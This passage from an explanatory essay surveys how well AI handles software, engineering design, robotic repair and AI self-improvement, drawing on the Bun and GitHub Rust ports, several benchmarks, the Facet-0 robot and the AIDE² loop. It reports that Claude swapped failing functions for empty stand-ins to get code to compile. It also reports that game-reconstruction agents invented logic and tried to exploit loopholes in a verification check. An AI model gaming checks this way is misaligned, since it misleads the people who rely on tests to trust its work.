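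The result no longer applies to current tools. In a follow-up, METR found that newer models do speed developers up materially, but it couldn't measure by how much because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, a saving of 25%. If the programmer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, so as not to risk having to do them by hand, the trial will measure no saving. Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time a task takes from start to finish is no longer a measure of how much of their own time it took. METR concluded that its method had become unreliable and began looking for others.

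The developers were wrong about their own speed, which is still a reason to treat programmers' estimates of what AI saved as weak evidence, including engineers' estimates for the large projects of 2026.

### Finding and patching security flaws

A security flaw is a fault that an attacker can exploit, and machines can search very effectively for the kind that makes a program crash. In fuzzing, one program feeds another enormous numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. The crash proves that there is a fault, and the input that caused it can be used to test the patch.

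DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether machines could find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. The systems had to find flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, prove that the flaws existed and patch them. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

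By the following spring, general-purpose models were good enough at finding software flaws to worry their makers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important programs. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several security benchmarks and had caused much less alarm.

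Some teams now run systems that find and patch software faults continuously. At Bun, a software project owned by Anthropic, a fuzzer passes each fault it finds to Claude, which reproduces it and writes a patch for people to review. By July 2026, about 100 billion runs had led to around 15 patches.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is the best-documented case of AI rebuilding a large program. It runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes with memory had caused a long series of leaks and crashes. The language Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run, but rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have halted other work for a year.

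Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, then put up to 64 copies of Claude to work. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes in it. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them.

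In the first attempts, copies of Claude that shared a folder undid each other's work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused this. When he asked for code that would compile, or turn into a program the computer could run, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the new code worked at first, and the compiler reported some 16,000 errors. Claude spent most of the remaining time on repairs. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May the new code passed all its tests on six kinds of computer, and Sumner merged it.

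The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed a year to do it. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so his estimate isn't neutral, but even a third of that effort would be far more than 11 days of one engineer's time.

The new version passed all the tests, but users and developers later found 19 things that had worked before and no longer did. One of these faults, a real counterpart to the February bill, came from a line in the Zig code that updated a list of files and checked the result at the same time. Claude translated it into a Rust command that looks almost identical, but Rust leaves that command and everything inside it out of the version that goes to users. As a result, the list was updated only in the developers' own builds. Sumner reports that all 19 faults have been fixed,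 and that the next version also removes 128 bugs that were in the old one.

### GitHub's slower route

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, used AI to help rewrite the program that runs sessions and tools for its coding agent, Copilot. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company moved the program to the Rust programming language piece by piece, making 128 separate changes in about 14 and a half weeks while continuing to release new versions. The finished program has more than 800,000 lines, and the AI cost roughly $120,000.

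Stephen Toub led the project to move the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust using Copilot, and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Downie (2026) quotes his estimate in *Making the migration affordable* that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and wrote the parts that connect the program to others.

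Jovanović also notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, but 14 and a half working weeks contain only about 580. The company had to rely on automatic tests and on reviewing selected parts, which is a new way of trusting a program that programmers at other companies use every day.

Both projects were ports, meaning they moved an existing program into another language without changing what it does. Danjou explains in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* why this is much easier than starting from scratch. A mature program contains years of fixes for odd cases that users ran into. A port keeps those fixes, and the old tests can check that they still work. Danjou's company now ships a Rust program that he couldn't have written himself.

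Andreas Kling used AI agents to move part of the web browser Ladybird to Rust. According to Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, he chose to start with a component that already had extensive tests, and he decided himself what the agents should translate.

### When nobody has written the tests

Agents do much worse without such a check, as the developer Maurice Heumann found when he used them to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that in the first month they produced very readable but incorrect code, inventing some of the logic and leaving out other parts. A reviewing agent approved it, partly because it accepted the explanations in the other agents' code comments. Trying to fix that month's work took longer than starting again would have.

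Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original game byte by byte. At first the agents tried to exploit loopholes in the check, and he had to close them. In the end 83% of the functions matched exactly. The models were the same kind as before, so most of the improvement must have come from the check.

A new design has no original to compare it with. Early in 2026 the software company Cursor let hundreds of AI agents build a web browser, and they wrote more than a million lines of code. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports that the browser could display Wikipedia, though it borrowed some important parts from existing projects. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain one of those projects, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought the design could never support a real browser engine. He favoured using AI for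 the job, but with people involved at every level.

AI can help build new systems quickly when people direct the design. According to Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*, seven engineers at Anthropic built a new system for storing the company's code, along with several related tools, and moved the company onto them in five months. A similar but harder project at Google took a larger team more than four years.

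### Whether the code stays maintainable

Programs need changes for as long as people use them, so code that works today can still be expensive if nobody can safely change it later. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder to change. Their experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a program, some with AI and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI and without knowing who had written it. The code written with AI was no harder to extend, and it had taken about 30% less time to write.

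That was one feature in one small program. A study by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that began using Cursor's AI tools with similar projects that had not. Output rose sharply at first, but the gain faded within months. The code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers, and these increases lasted. The researchers concluded that the extra complexity later slowed the projects down.

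The two results are compatible. A developer who adds one feature with AI may write perfectly good code, while a project that accepts many more features than before may still become a mess. Both studies used tools from before 2026, and later models could be better at tidying up. They are already good at it when someone asks. Microsoft let an agent work for ten months on .NET, the foundation for a great many business programs, which Microsoft ranks among the most complex and closely scrutinised open-source code in the world. daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* summarises the results:

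| | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All proposed changes | 67.9% |
| Clean-up and removal of code | 84.7% |
| Making code run faster | 54.5% |
| Before the team wrote proper instructions | 41.7% |
| After it wrote them | about 71% |

The agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535, so the overall rate presumably leaves out those still awaiting a decision. The agent did best on well-defined, mechanical work and struggled with decisions about the program's structure. About two thirds of the lines it added were tests, but an agent that misunderstands what a program should do can build the same mistake into its tests. If the same agent had written both the first billing patch and its tests, the tests might have treated £560 as the correct amount for February.

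### What programmers still do

Agents are now faster than a skilled programmer, and usually cheaper, at translating a large program, cleaning up old code or fixing a fault that a test can reproduce. In the Bun project they also beat a team. The people in these projects did other work. Sumner decided how the translation should look and changed the process whenever it produced bad code. Heumann invented the check, Kling chose the component, and the .NET team got far better results after it wrote down how its project worked.

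Much of this work is specifying what the program should do and checking that it does it. Checking is a growing share. According to daily.dev, reviewing code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck for the .NET team. Agents can do part of the reviewing, as they did at Bun, where they caught serious errors in code that had compiled successfully. But people still have to decide what the program should do. For example, a landlord has to decide how much a tenant who leaves on 30 January should pay.

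AI is better suited to software than to other kinds of engineering, largely because much of the checking is automatic. For example, before sending out any new bills, the landlord could run the old and new versions of the billing program on ten years of past tenancies, including every February, and look at each bill that differed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

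## How well machines design, assemble and repair physical things

Pump designers can also check some of their work automatically, using simulations to predict flow, heat and stress before anyone casts a part. But eventually someone has to build a pump and test whether it leaks. So far, AI has done best at tasks that can be done entirely on a computer, and worst at those where a robot has to touch something worn or broken.

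### Reading drawings and meeting tolerances

Engineers use drawings to tell each other what to make. A drawing shows a part from several sides and gives its dimensions and their tolerances, meaning how far each dimension may stray from the stated figure. Suppose a drawing specifies an 11.95 mm pump shaft and a 12.00 mm hole, each give or take 0.03 mm. Some pairs won't fit, because the largest permitted shaft is 11.98 mm and the smallest permitted hole is 11.97 mm. The mistake is easy to miss because the stated shaft size is smaller than the hole's, but a designer has to notice it before a workshop makes ten thousand of each.

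*MechVQA* (2026) tests AI models with 21,000 questions about 3,300 mechanical drawings, and describes general-purpose models as brittle at reading them. Models that had learned only from worked examples tended to miss the one note needed to answer a question, or to interpret the same part differently in two views. They also gave answers that looked plausible but broke a constraint.

*LED-BENCH* (2026) tests models on large engineering drawings. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59% on mechanical drawings, 50% on transport and 49% on architecture. Its average across the three fields was 53%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Given that improvement, and because the results don't include the stronger GPT-6 models, these scores will probably be out of date soon. Still, a drawing can contain dozens of dimensions, and a model that reads each one correctly 95% of the time has only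 a 36% chance of reading 20 of them without a mistake.

Few of these benchmarks test people on the same questions. One exception is DrawingVQA, for which practitioners helped write questions about construction drawings. *CivilCADBench* (2026) reports that DrawingVQA showed a large gap between the models and professionals.

Other benchmarks test designs instead of answers. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, which runs each proposed design in an engineering simulator and covers nine fields, including mechanical systems, structures and analogue chips. *SimuVerity* (2026) sets 101 tasks in Simulink, a program that engineers use to simulate machines and their controls. An agent builds a working simulation from a written requirement. The graders check whether the simulated system meets the requirement under a range of conditions, because a simulation can run without errors and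 still describe a pump that overheats in hot weather.

Simulators turn part of design into a verifiable task, and reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks. Progress on such tasks seems steady. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested many models that anyone can download and found that newer and larger ones were better at building mechanical simulations. But engineers choose what goes into a simulator, such as how much friction a seal has. If they choose badly, the AI will get better at designing pumps that work in the simulator but may not work in reality.

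### Who won at chip layout?

The best-known dispute over whether AI has beaten human designers is about the layout of computer chips. A section of a chip can contain hundreds of large components, called macros, and millions of small ones. Their positions determine how long the wires are, which affects the chip's speed and power use. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program they had trained could arrange these components in under six hours. They judged its layouts to be at least as good as those of human engineers, who can take months.

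The program placed the macros on a grid one at a time, rather as if it were playing a board game, and ordinary software then filled in the small components. Only then did the program receive its reward:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. These quantities are quick to calculate, whereas a full analysis of speed and power takes much longer. The program was first trained on sections of earlier chips so that it wouldn't have to start from scratch on each new one.

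Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher in San Diego, wrote a favourable commentary for *Nature* but later withdrew it. His group had rebuilt Google's method and reported in 2023 that it generally did worse than a commercial tool. It also did worse than simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes and keeps those that help, along with a few that don't. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated and let Google's paper stand with an addendum. Google says it has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips.

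Google's continued use of its chip-layout method is good evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence that it beats an engineer with the best commercial software, because outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Google's own chips. Specialists argued for years about which tools and how much preparation each side should have had, even though chip layout ought to be one of the easier contests to judge, since a computer calculates the score.

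### The "artificial general engineer"

Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus wants to speed up the design of nearly everything. In June 2026, when it had about 150 employees, it announced $12 billion in new investment. Bezos said it can take ten years to give a customer the same jet engine with 10% more thrust, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*. He wants to give engineers "a set of tools" that would make the whole process ten times faster or better. He and his co-founder, Vik Bajaj, insist that success would lead to more human engineers, because more people could build what they imagine. They have an obvious reason to reassure engineers, because they hope to sell to the companies that employ them. Axios thought the system looked like both a replacement for engineers and an assistant to them.

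In November, Bezos claimed that the system does six to nine months of design work in 12 hours, which would make design at least 360 times faster in calendar time. His target for the jet engine is only a tenfold speedup. Amdahl's law would explain most of the difference, because faster design doesn't shorten the prototyping and testing that an engine still needs.

The founders acknowledge that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on. *Prometheus and the Artificial General Engineer*, a commentary for mechanical engineers, points out that companies keep the best data private, in test reports, supplier complaints and the memories of engineers who never wrote down why a part changed. Bezos was reportedly trying to raise $100 billion to buy manufacturing companies, which could give Prometheus records linking a design to how a factory made it and how it eventually failed. As of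 June, the commentary found no public product, customer case study or benchmark. The November claim is more specific, but it comes from the company, and no outside engineer seems to have published a test of the designs.

### More than people can tell

Those engineers could not have put some of their unwritten knowledge into words. Michael Polanyi summed up such tacit knowledge by saying that people know more than they can tell. In his bicycle example, a cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At twice the speed, the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner. Polanyi also described a machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine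 worked well in Germany.

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so people find seeing and moving easy and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought people find it hard mainly because they are not very good at it.

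The paradox describes what researchers had found difficult and is not a law. Robots have since learned to walk, dance and do parkour. But the pattern persisted in 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem while robots were still slower than technicians at swapping network cables.

Neural networks avoid part of Polanyi's difficulty by learning from examples, but the examples have to include whatever the expert was responding to. A video of a mechanic turning a stiff shaft doesn't record the resistance the mechanic felt.

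### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Brooks made that objection to robotics companies in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, in September 2025. Tesla and Figure had announced that they would train their humanoid robots mainly on videos of people doing things with their hands. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks learned from huge amounts of data with little human instruction.

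Brooks replied that in all three cases engineers had first prepared the data to suit the task. Speech recognisers start from sound already split into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks keep neighbouring points together, an arrangement inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models benefit from writing, which people invented to carry language to readers elsewhere. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks concluded that developers don't yet know what data to collect.

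Human touch produces a lot of information to record. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some receptors detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long.

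The experiment can support either side. The woman was much clumsier without feeling in her fingertips, but she still lit the match in 28 seconds, which might be acceptable for a robot that works all night. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and a robot trained only on video can't learn about those. She also had decades of practice from when her fingertips had feeling.

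Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, shares the doubts about video. He says in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* that pictures of people don't reveal their detailed motions. Robots can practise without limit in simulation, but the article says that a task that is easy in a simulator can fail on a real robot because of friction, soft materials or lighting. Brooks also quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold towels but not to fit a bearing.

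Brooks expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoids, even ones with minimal dexterity. He isn't a neutral judge, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. He also admits he was astonished that language models worked without the experience of the world that researchers had thought they would need, so experts have been wrong before about what data a skill requires. But engineers can test his prediction that robots will need data about forces to do precise work.

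### Fitting a memory module

In *Facet-0*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore trained a robot policy with data of that kind. Their robot arm installs parts in a desktop computer, with gaps of only 0.1 to 0.3 mm. Cameras are enough to guide a memory module to its slot. In the last millimetre, though, a small error can make the module catch on the rim, and the gripper often hides the slot from view. A module that is jamming can look the same on camera as one that is going in.

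A sensor in the robot's wrist can tell them apart, because a jam makes the force rise while the part stops moving. Deng and colleagues collected about 1,000 hours of recordings in which every movement came with its force readings. The people guiding the arm during the demonstrations could feel those forces too. The researchers then trained the policy in three steps:

1. The policy learned to propose the next movements together with the forces they would produce at the wrist. Only the movements go to the robot. Making the policy predict the forces means that it has to learn what its own actions do to the part.
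2. The robot tried the tasks, with people stepping in when it got stuck. A second network, called a critic, learned to estimate how well each proposed movement would turn out, taking the predicted forces into account. The researchers then trained the policy further on the moments that had gone better than the critic expected.
3. A small additional network practised on the actual robot with the actual part, within fixed limits on where the arm could move.

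Their reward for the second step, slightly simplified, was:

reward = done × (1 + β × share of time saved) − α × excess force

"Done" is 1 when the robot completes a stage and 0 otherwise. Excess force is the amount by which the force exceeds a preset limit, as a fraction of that limit. If α and β are both 1, a robot that seats a module in half the allowed time without excess force earns 1.5. If it had also pushed at 1.4 times the limit for ten control steps, it would lose 0.4 for each step and end up with −2.5. The robot therefore learns that forcing the module into place is worse than failing without excess force.

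Deng and colleagues compared Facet-0 with five other robot policies that they had trained on the same recordings. They ran 20 trials for each method and task:

| Part to install | Best rival | Facet-0 before step 3 | Facet-0 after step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory module | 35% | 45% | 95% |
| Processor | 20% | 45% | 85% |
| Disk | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| Graphics card | 10% | 35% | 85% |
| Processor socket lever | 5% | 0% | 50% |

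The hard part of fitting a memory module was aligning it with the slot. Facet-0 aligned it in 95% of trials, while the five other methods did so in 10% to 35%. Nearly all the methods picked up the module every time.

Two of the rivals also received force readings, but they averaged only 9% and 14% success over the five tasks. So Brooks was right that forces matter, but besides receiving the readings, the policy had to learn which forces were a bad sign. When the researchers removed forces from the prediction, the critic and the final practice together, success with the memory module fell from 95% to 45%, and the sideways force on the part rose fivefold. Removing forces from any one of these changed the result by only one or two trials, which could be luck.

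Most of Facet-0's lead came from practice on the task. Before that practice, it seated the memory module in nine of 20 trials and the best rival did so in seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate run, Facet-0 needed only about ten minutes of practice to reach 90% success with the module. The researchers also tested a memory module that was heavier and had a stiffer latch than any in the training data. After each method got ten demonstrations and three hours of training, Facet-0 succeeded 45% of the time, while no rival did better than 5%.

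Even 19 successes in 20 trials could come from a robot whose true success rate is 75%. A complete computer also needs several parts. If the success rates in the table are right and failures are independent, the robot would install a memory module, a processor, a disk and a graphics card without a failure about 65% of the time. That rate is remarkable for parts that must fit to within a fraction of a millimetre, but it is too low for a computer factory.

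### Following pictures, and recovering from mistakes

In these trials, Deng and colleagues chose the tasks and trained the robot for them. A general-purpose repair robot would have to work out what to do from a manual. *JARVIS* (2026) tests this ability with simulated LEGO. An AI model gets step-by-step pictures and a view of the table, then writes programs that move a robot arm. Each task adds between 1 and 29 bricks to a partly built model.

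The best of nine AI models scored 17.39 out of 100, with partial credit for bricks that ended up near the right place. The average score rose from 7.88 to 14.71 when the researchers replaced basic controls with ready-made skills for tasks such as grasping and placing a brick. The models struggled most with long jobs. With a simple starting structure, three of the models averaged 40 when they had one or two bricks to add, and 18 when they had three to five. The models also had difficulty understanding the pictures. In a separate planning test, no model identified more than about a quarter of the required steps.

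The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Models of about the same age scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but later models mastered those games within months. The LEGO scores may rise just as quickly. The simulated robot also had no sense of touch.

Poor recovery from mistakes may be a harder weakness to fix. *JARVIS* tested recovery on 25 tasks, and attempts to recover raised the average score only from 54.7 to 55.1. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in robot policies, also in simulation. The researchers had six policies attempt household tasks and saved the situations in which something had gone wrong, such as a dropped bowl. They then started new trials from 2,178 of these situations, all of which a robot could in principle still fix.

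On the standard tasks, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of task. When it started from a failure, it succeeded only 16% to 33% of the time. Liu and colleagues divided the failures into four levels. The easiest, such as a missed grasp, need only another attempt, and the best policies succeeded on 39% to 57% of them. In the hardest, the robot has knocked an unrelated object into the way and has to clear it before continuing. No policy succeeded on more than about 12% of these on any type of task, and all of them scored zero on the largest set of tasks.

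These policies had been trained mostly on recordings of successful attempts, so they had few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Liu and colleagues collected more than 3,000 recordings of people steering the robot through such recoveries and trained two of the policies on them as well. OpenVLA-OFT improved by only one to four percentage points. Having the robot look at the scene more often between movements also helped.

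Facet-0 gives more reason for optimism. Before its final practice, it recovered from 81% of the failures it detected while installing a disk, compared with 44% for a simpler training method that used the same data. Deng and colleagues had deliberately kept the moments when the robot recovered, and rewarded them separately from the preceding failures. But a robot faces far fewer possible situations when an installation goes slightly wrong than it does in a kitchen.

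### Why repair is harder than assembly

Factories make assembly easier by removing variation. In the Facet-0 trials, an automatic feeder supplied the parts and a fixture held the computer case. A repair robot has to handle the variation that comes with use. After twelve winters, a heating pump may have limescale on its fittings and sealant from the last repair, and two pumps that were identical when they left the factory will usually have worn differently.

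Wear also makes it harder to set the force limits that a robot relies on. Deng and colleagues set a limit for each stage, such as 70 newtons for pressing in a memory module and 8 newtons for seating a processor on its fragile pins, but nobody can look up the right limit for a rusted screw. Too little force won't move the screw, and too much will shear off its head, creating a second fault to repair. A mechanic can feel whether the screw is starting to give, and applies penetrating oil if it seems stuck.

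Before any of that, someone has to find the fault. Take the pump whose motor hums while its shaft stays still, and suppose that a mechanic puts the chance of a dead capacitor at 50%, grit at 30% and a seized bearing at 20%. Checking for them takes 10, 40 and 60 minutes. If each check is conclusive, the quickest strategy on average is to divide each probability by the time its check takes and begin with the highest result. That means checking the capacitor, then looking for grit, then examining the bearing:

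10 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 minutes

The reverse order takes 60 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 97 minutes. A language model trained on enough repair forums could probably supply reasonable probabilities, but the times depend on who does the checking. If a robot needs two hours to open the casing, the repair will be slow even with an excellent diagnosis. Unlike rerunning a crashed program, opening a casing can also cause damage, such as a torn gasket.

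Assembly tests such as Facet-0's measure only the last part of many repairs. Before a robot can install a new part, it has to find the fault, reach the damaged part and remove it without breaking anything else.

Owners can make repairs more like assembly by replacing a whole unit instead of mending it. The landlord's robot could swap the entire pump and leave the diagnosis to somebody at a workbench. This costs more in parts, and the old pump may still be stuck to the pipes, but the robot needs much less judgement.

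### Robots in the data centre

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, already work largely this way. The equipment is standardised, the floors are level, and monitoring software reports which server has stopped responding. Technicians mostly swap parts, but they also reseat them, taking them out and pushing them back in to restore a poor connection.

Microsoft researchers have been working on robots for these jobs for several years. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, proposed systems in which software directs robots to repair the hardware automatically. One of their prototypes handles transceivers, small plug-in units that connect a network cable to a machine. It has to grip a transceiver without disturbing the cables packed around it, because a careless repair can cause new failures. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft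 Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers*, operators therefore leave most hardware alone until it fails, and the researchers hope careful robots could service it earlier. In a later Microsoft project, one robot arm moves the cables aside while another plugs in the transceiver, and they have done this on real equipment.

Meta's trials come closest to having machines maintain the computers that AI runs on. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by *WIRED*, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. At a site in Altoona, Iowa, two robots with two arms each have been practising cable work since June 2025. Robots at a site in Ohio are reseating components, and Meta is also testing an arm that turns servers off and on. The simplest device is a mechanical finger that presses a small computer's power button when it receives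 a remote command. Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026) reports that some sites already use it routinely.

The Altoona robots are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. One worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles, but the robot doesn't fully work yet. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't manage the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are built for AI. Even its older inventory robots, which only move around and scan equipment, have trouble with corners and cables on the floor. Their cameras are greyscale, so they can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told *WIRED* that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

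Bai reports that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple operations. Since then, the hardware has become cheaper and the AI models controlling it much more capable. Some customers want robots because data centres could then run hotter and in the dark. A building designed for robots could have wider gaps and simpler connectors, so the robots would need less skill.

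Meta doesn't seem to expect to do without people soon. TechRepublic reports that the company has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Swapping cables is a small part of what self-sufficient AI would have to do, since a data centre also depends on cooling pumps, power lines and chip plants that these robots don't work on.

### Robots against technicians

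No published trial seems to have compared robots and human technicians repairing the same faults and recorded both time and success rate. The reports on Meta say that its robots are slower, but not by how much or how often they fail. Facet-0 finished its tasks 40% faster than an expert steering the same robot arm remotely. That doesn't show that a robot could keep up with a technician working by hand, who can press a memory module into place in a few seconds.

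A robot that took three times as long as a technician could still be worth having, because by working around the clock it would do as many jobs in a day as a technician does in an eight-hour shift. Supervision matters more than speed. In the disk trials, before the final practice, Facet-0 needed a person to take over 24% of the time. If each takeover lasted as long as the job itself, one person could look after about four robots at best, and fewer if two got stuck at once. If every robot had its own supervisor, as a cautious company might want around expensive servers, the robots would save no labour.

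## How far AI improves AI

AI research involves much less handling of worn and broken things than pump repair does. A researcher who wants a better language model mostly writes code and runs experiments, and failed experiments rarely cause physical damage. So machines have got further at improving AI than at repairing pumps. How much further depends on what is meant by "self-improvement", because people use the word for several different activities.

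### Four activities with one name

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" cover work that differs greatly in ambition. In the least ambitious kind, a model revises its own answer. It drafts a patch for the billing program, criticises the draft and rewrites it, but nothing carries over to the next problem. Revision works well when the criticism comes from outside the model, for example from a failing test. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency much more than accuracy.

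A model can also train on its own output. In reinforcement learning on code, for example, a model learns from repairs selected using tests. The improvement lasts, but a model that trains on its own unchecked output can lose information it had learned. Suppose a model writes 1,000 repair reports to train its successor, and on average mentions a cracked impeller in one report per thousand. There is a 37% chance that none of the reports mentions it, and a successor trained only on those reports would have no information about the fault.

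Some agents rewrite their own scaffolding, the software around the model, while the model's weights stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for agents built on a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests the modified agents on SWE-bench and another programming benchmark, and uses their scores to decide which to keep.

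Finally, AI can do the research that produces the next model, which is closest to what Good had in mind. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI left this contribution out of the 81-page document it published about the models.

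### One loop, step by step

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system called AIDE² at the company Weco AI. It rewrites the code of a research agent, whose job is to improve other code against a measurable target, such as the accuracy of a small trained model. The loop works like this:

1. A second agent, the rewriter, reads the best research agent's code and the grades of earlier versions, then proposes a change.
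2. The changed research agent works on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. It sees a public score for every solution it tries.
3. It hands in one solution per task. The system scores these on data the agent has never seen, and the average is the agent's grade.
4. If the grade beats the best so far, the changed agent becomes the one to edit next. Otherwise the system discards the change. Then the rewriter proposes another.

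Because the budget is fixed, an agent can raise its grade only by searching better. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, and one successful change replaced that rule with a different search policy. Others compressed the agent's notes so that it could remember more. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the rewriter and Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agent. Neither model changed during the run.

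In eight days the rewriter proposed 99 changes, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The first two of the seven changes came within six proposals, and the other five took 79 more. Of two further runs, one kept only two changes and the other only four.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent's grade depends partly on luck. Suppose all the changes were worthless and the grades differed only by chance. The second agent would have a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third would have a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. A run of 100 agents would then keep, on average,

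1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 changes.

The three runs kept an average of 4.3.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes. The final agent beat the original on all four, and matched or beat the one Weco's engineers had built. One benchmark, improving a weather-forecasting program, was unlike any task in the loop. The final agent found nearly the same large improvement in all three attempts, while the original and the engineers' agent each found something comparable at most once. So at least some of the changes were real improvements.

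The outside tests also give the best indication of where the gains level off. On two of them, including the weather task, the version from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85. The last two changes the loop kept raised the grade but didn't help on those two tests.

An intelligence explosion would require each improved agent to also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by making one of the improved research agents the rewriter. It found further improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was a better rewriter than the engineers' agent. Luck affects both the rewriting and the research, and enough repeat runs to average it out would have cost too much.

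### What the check lets through

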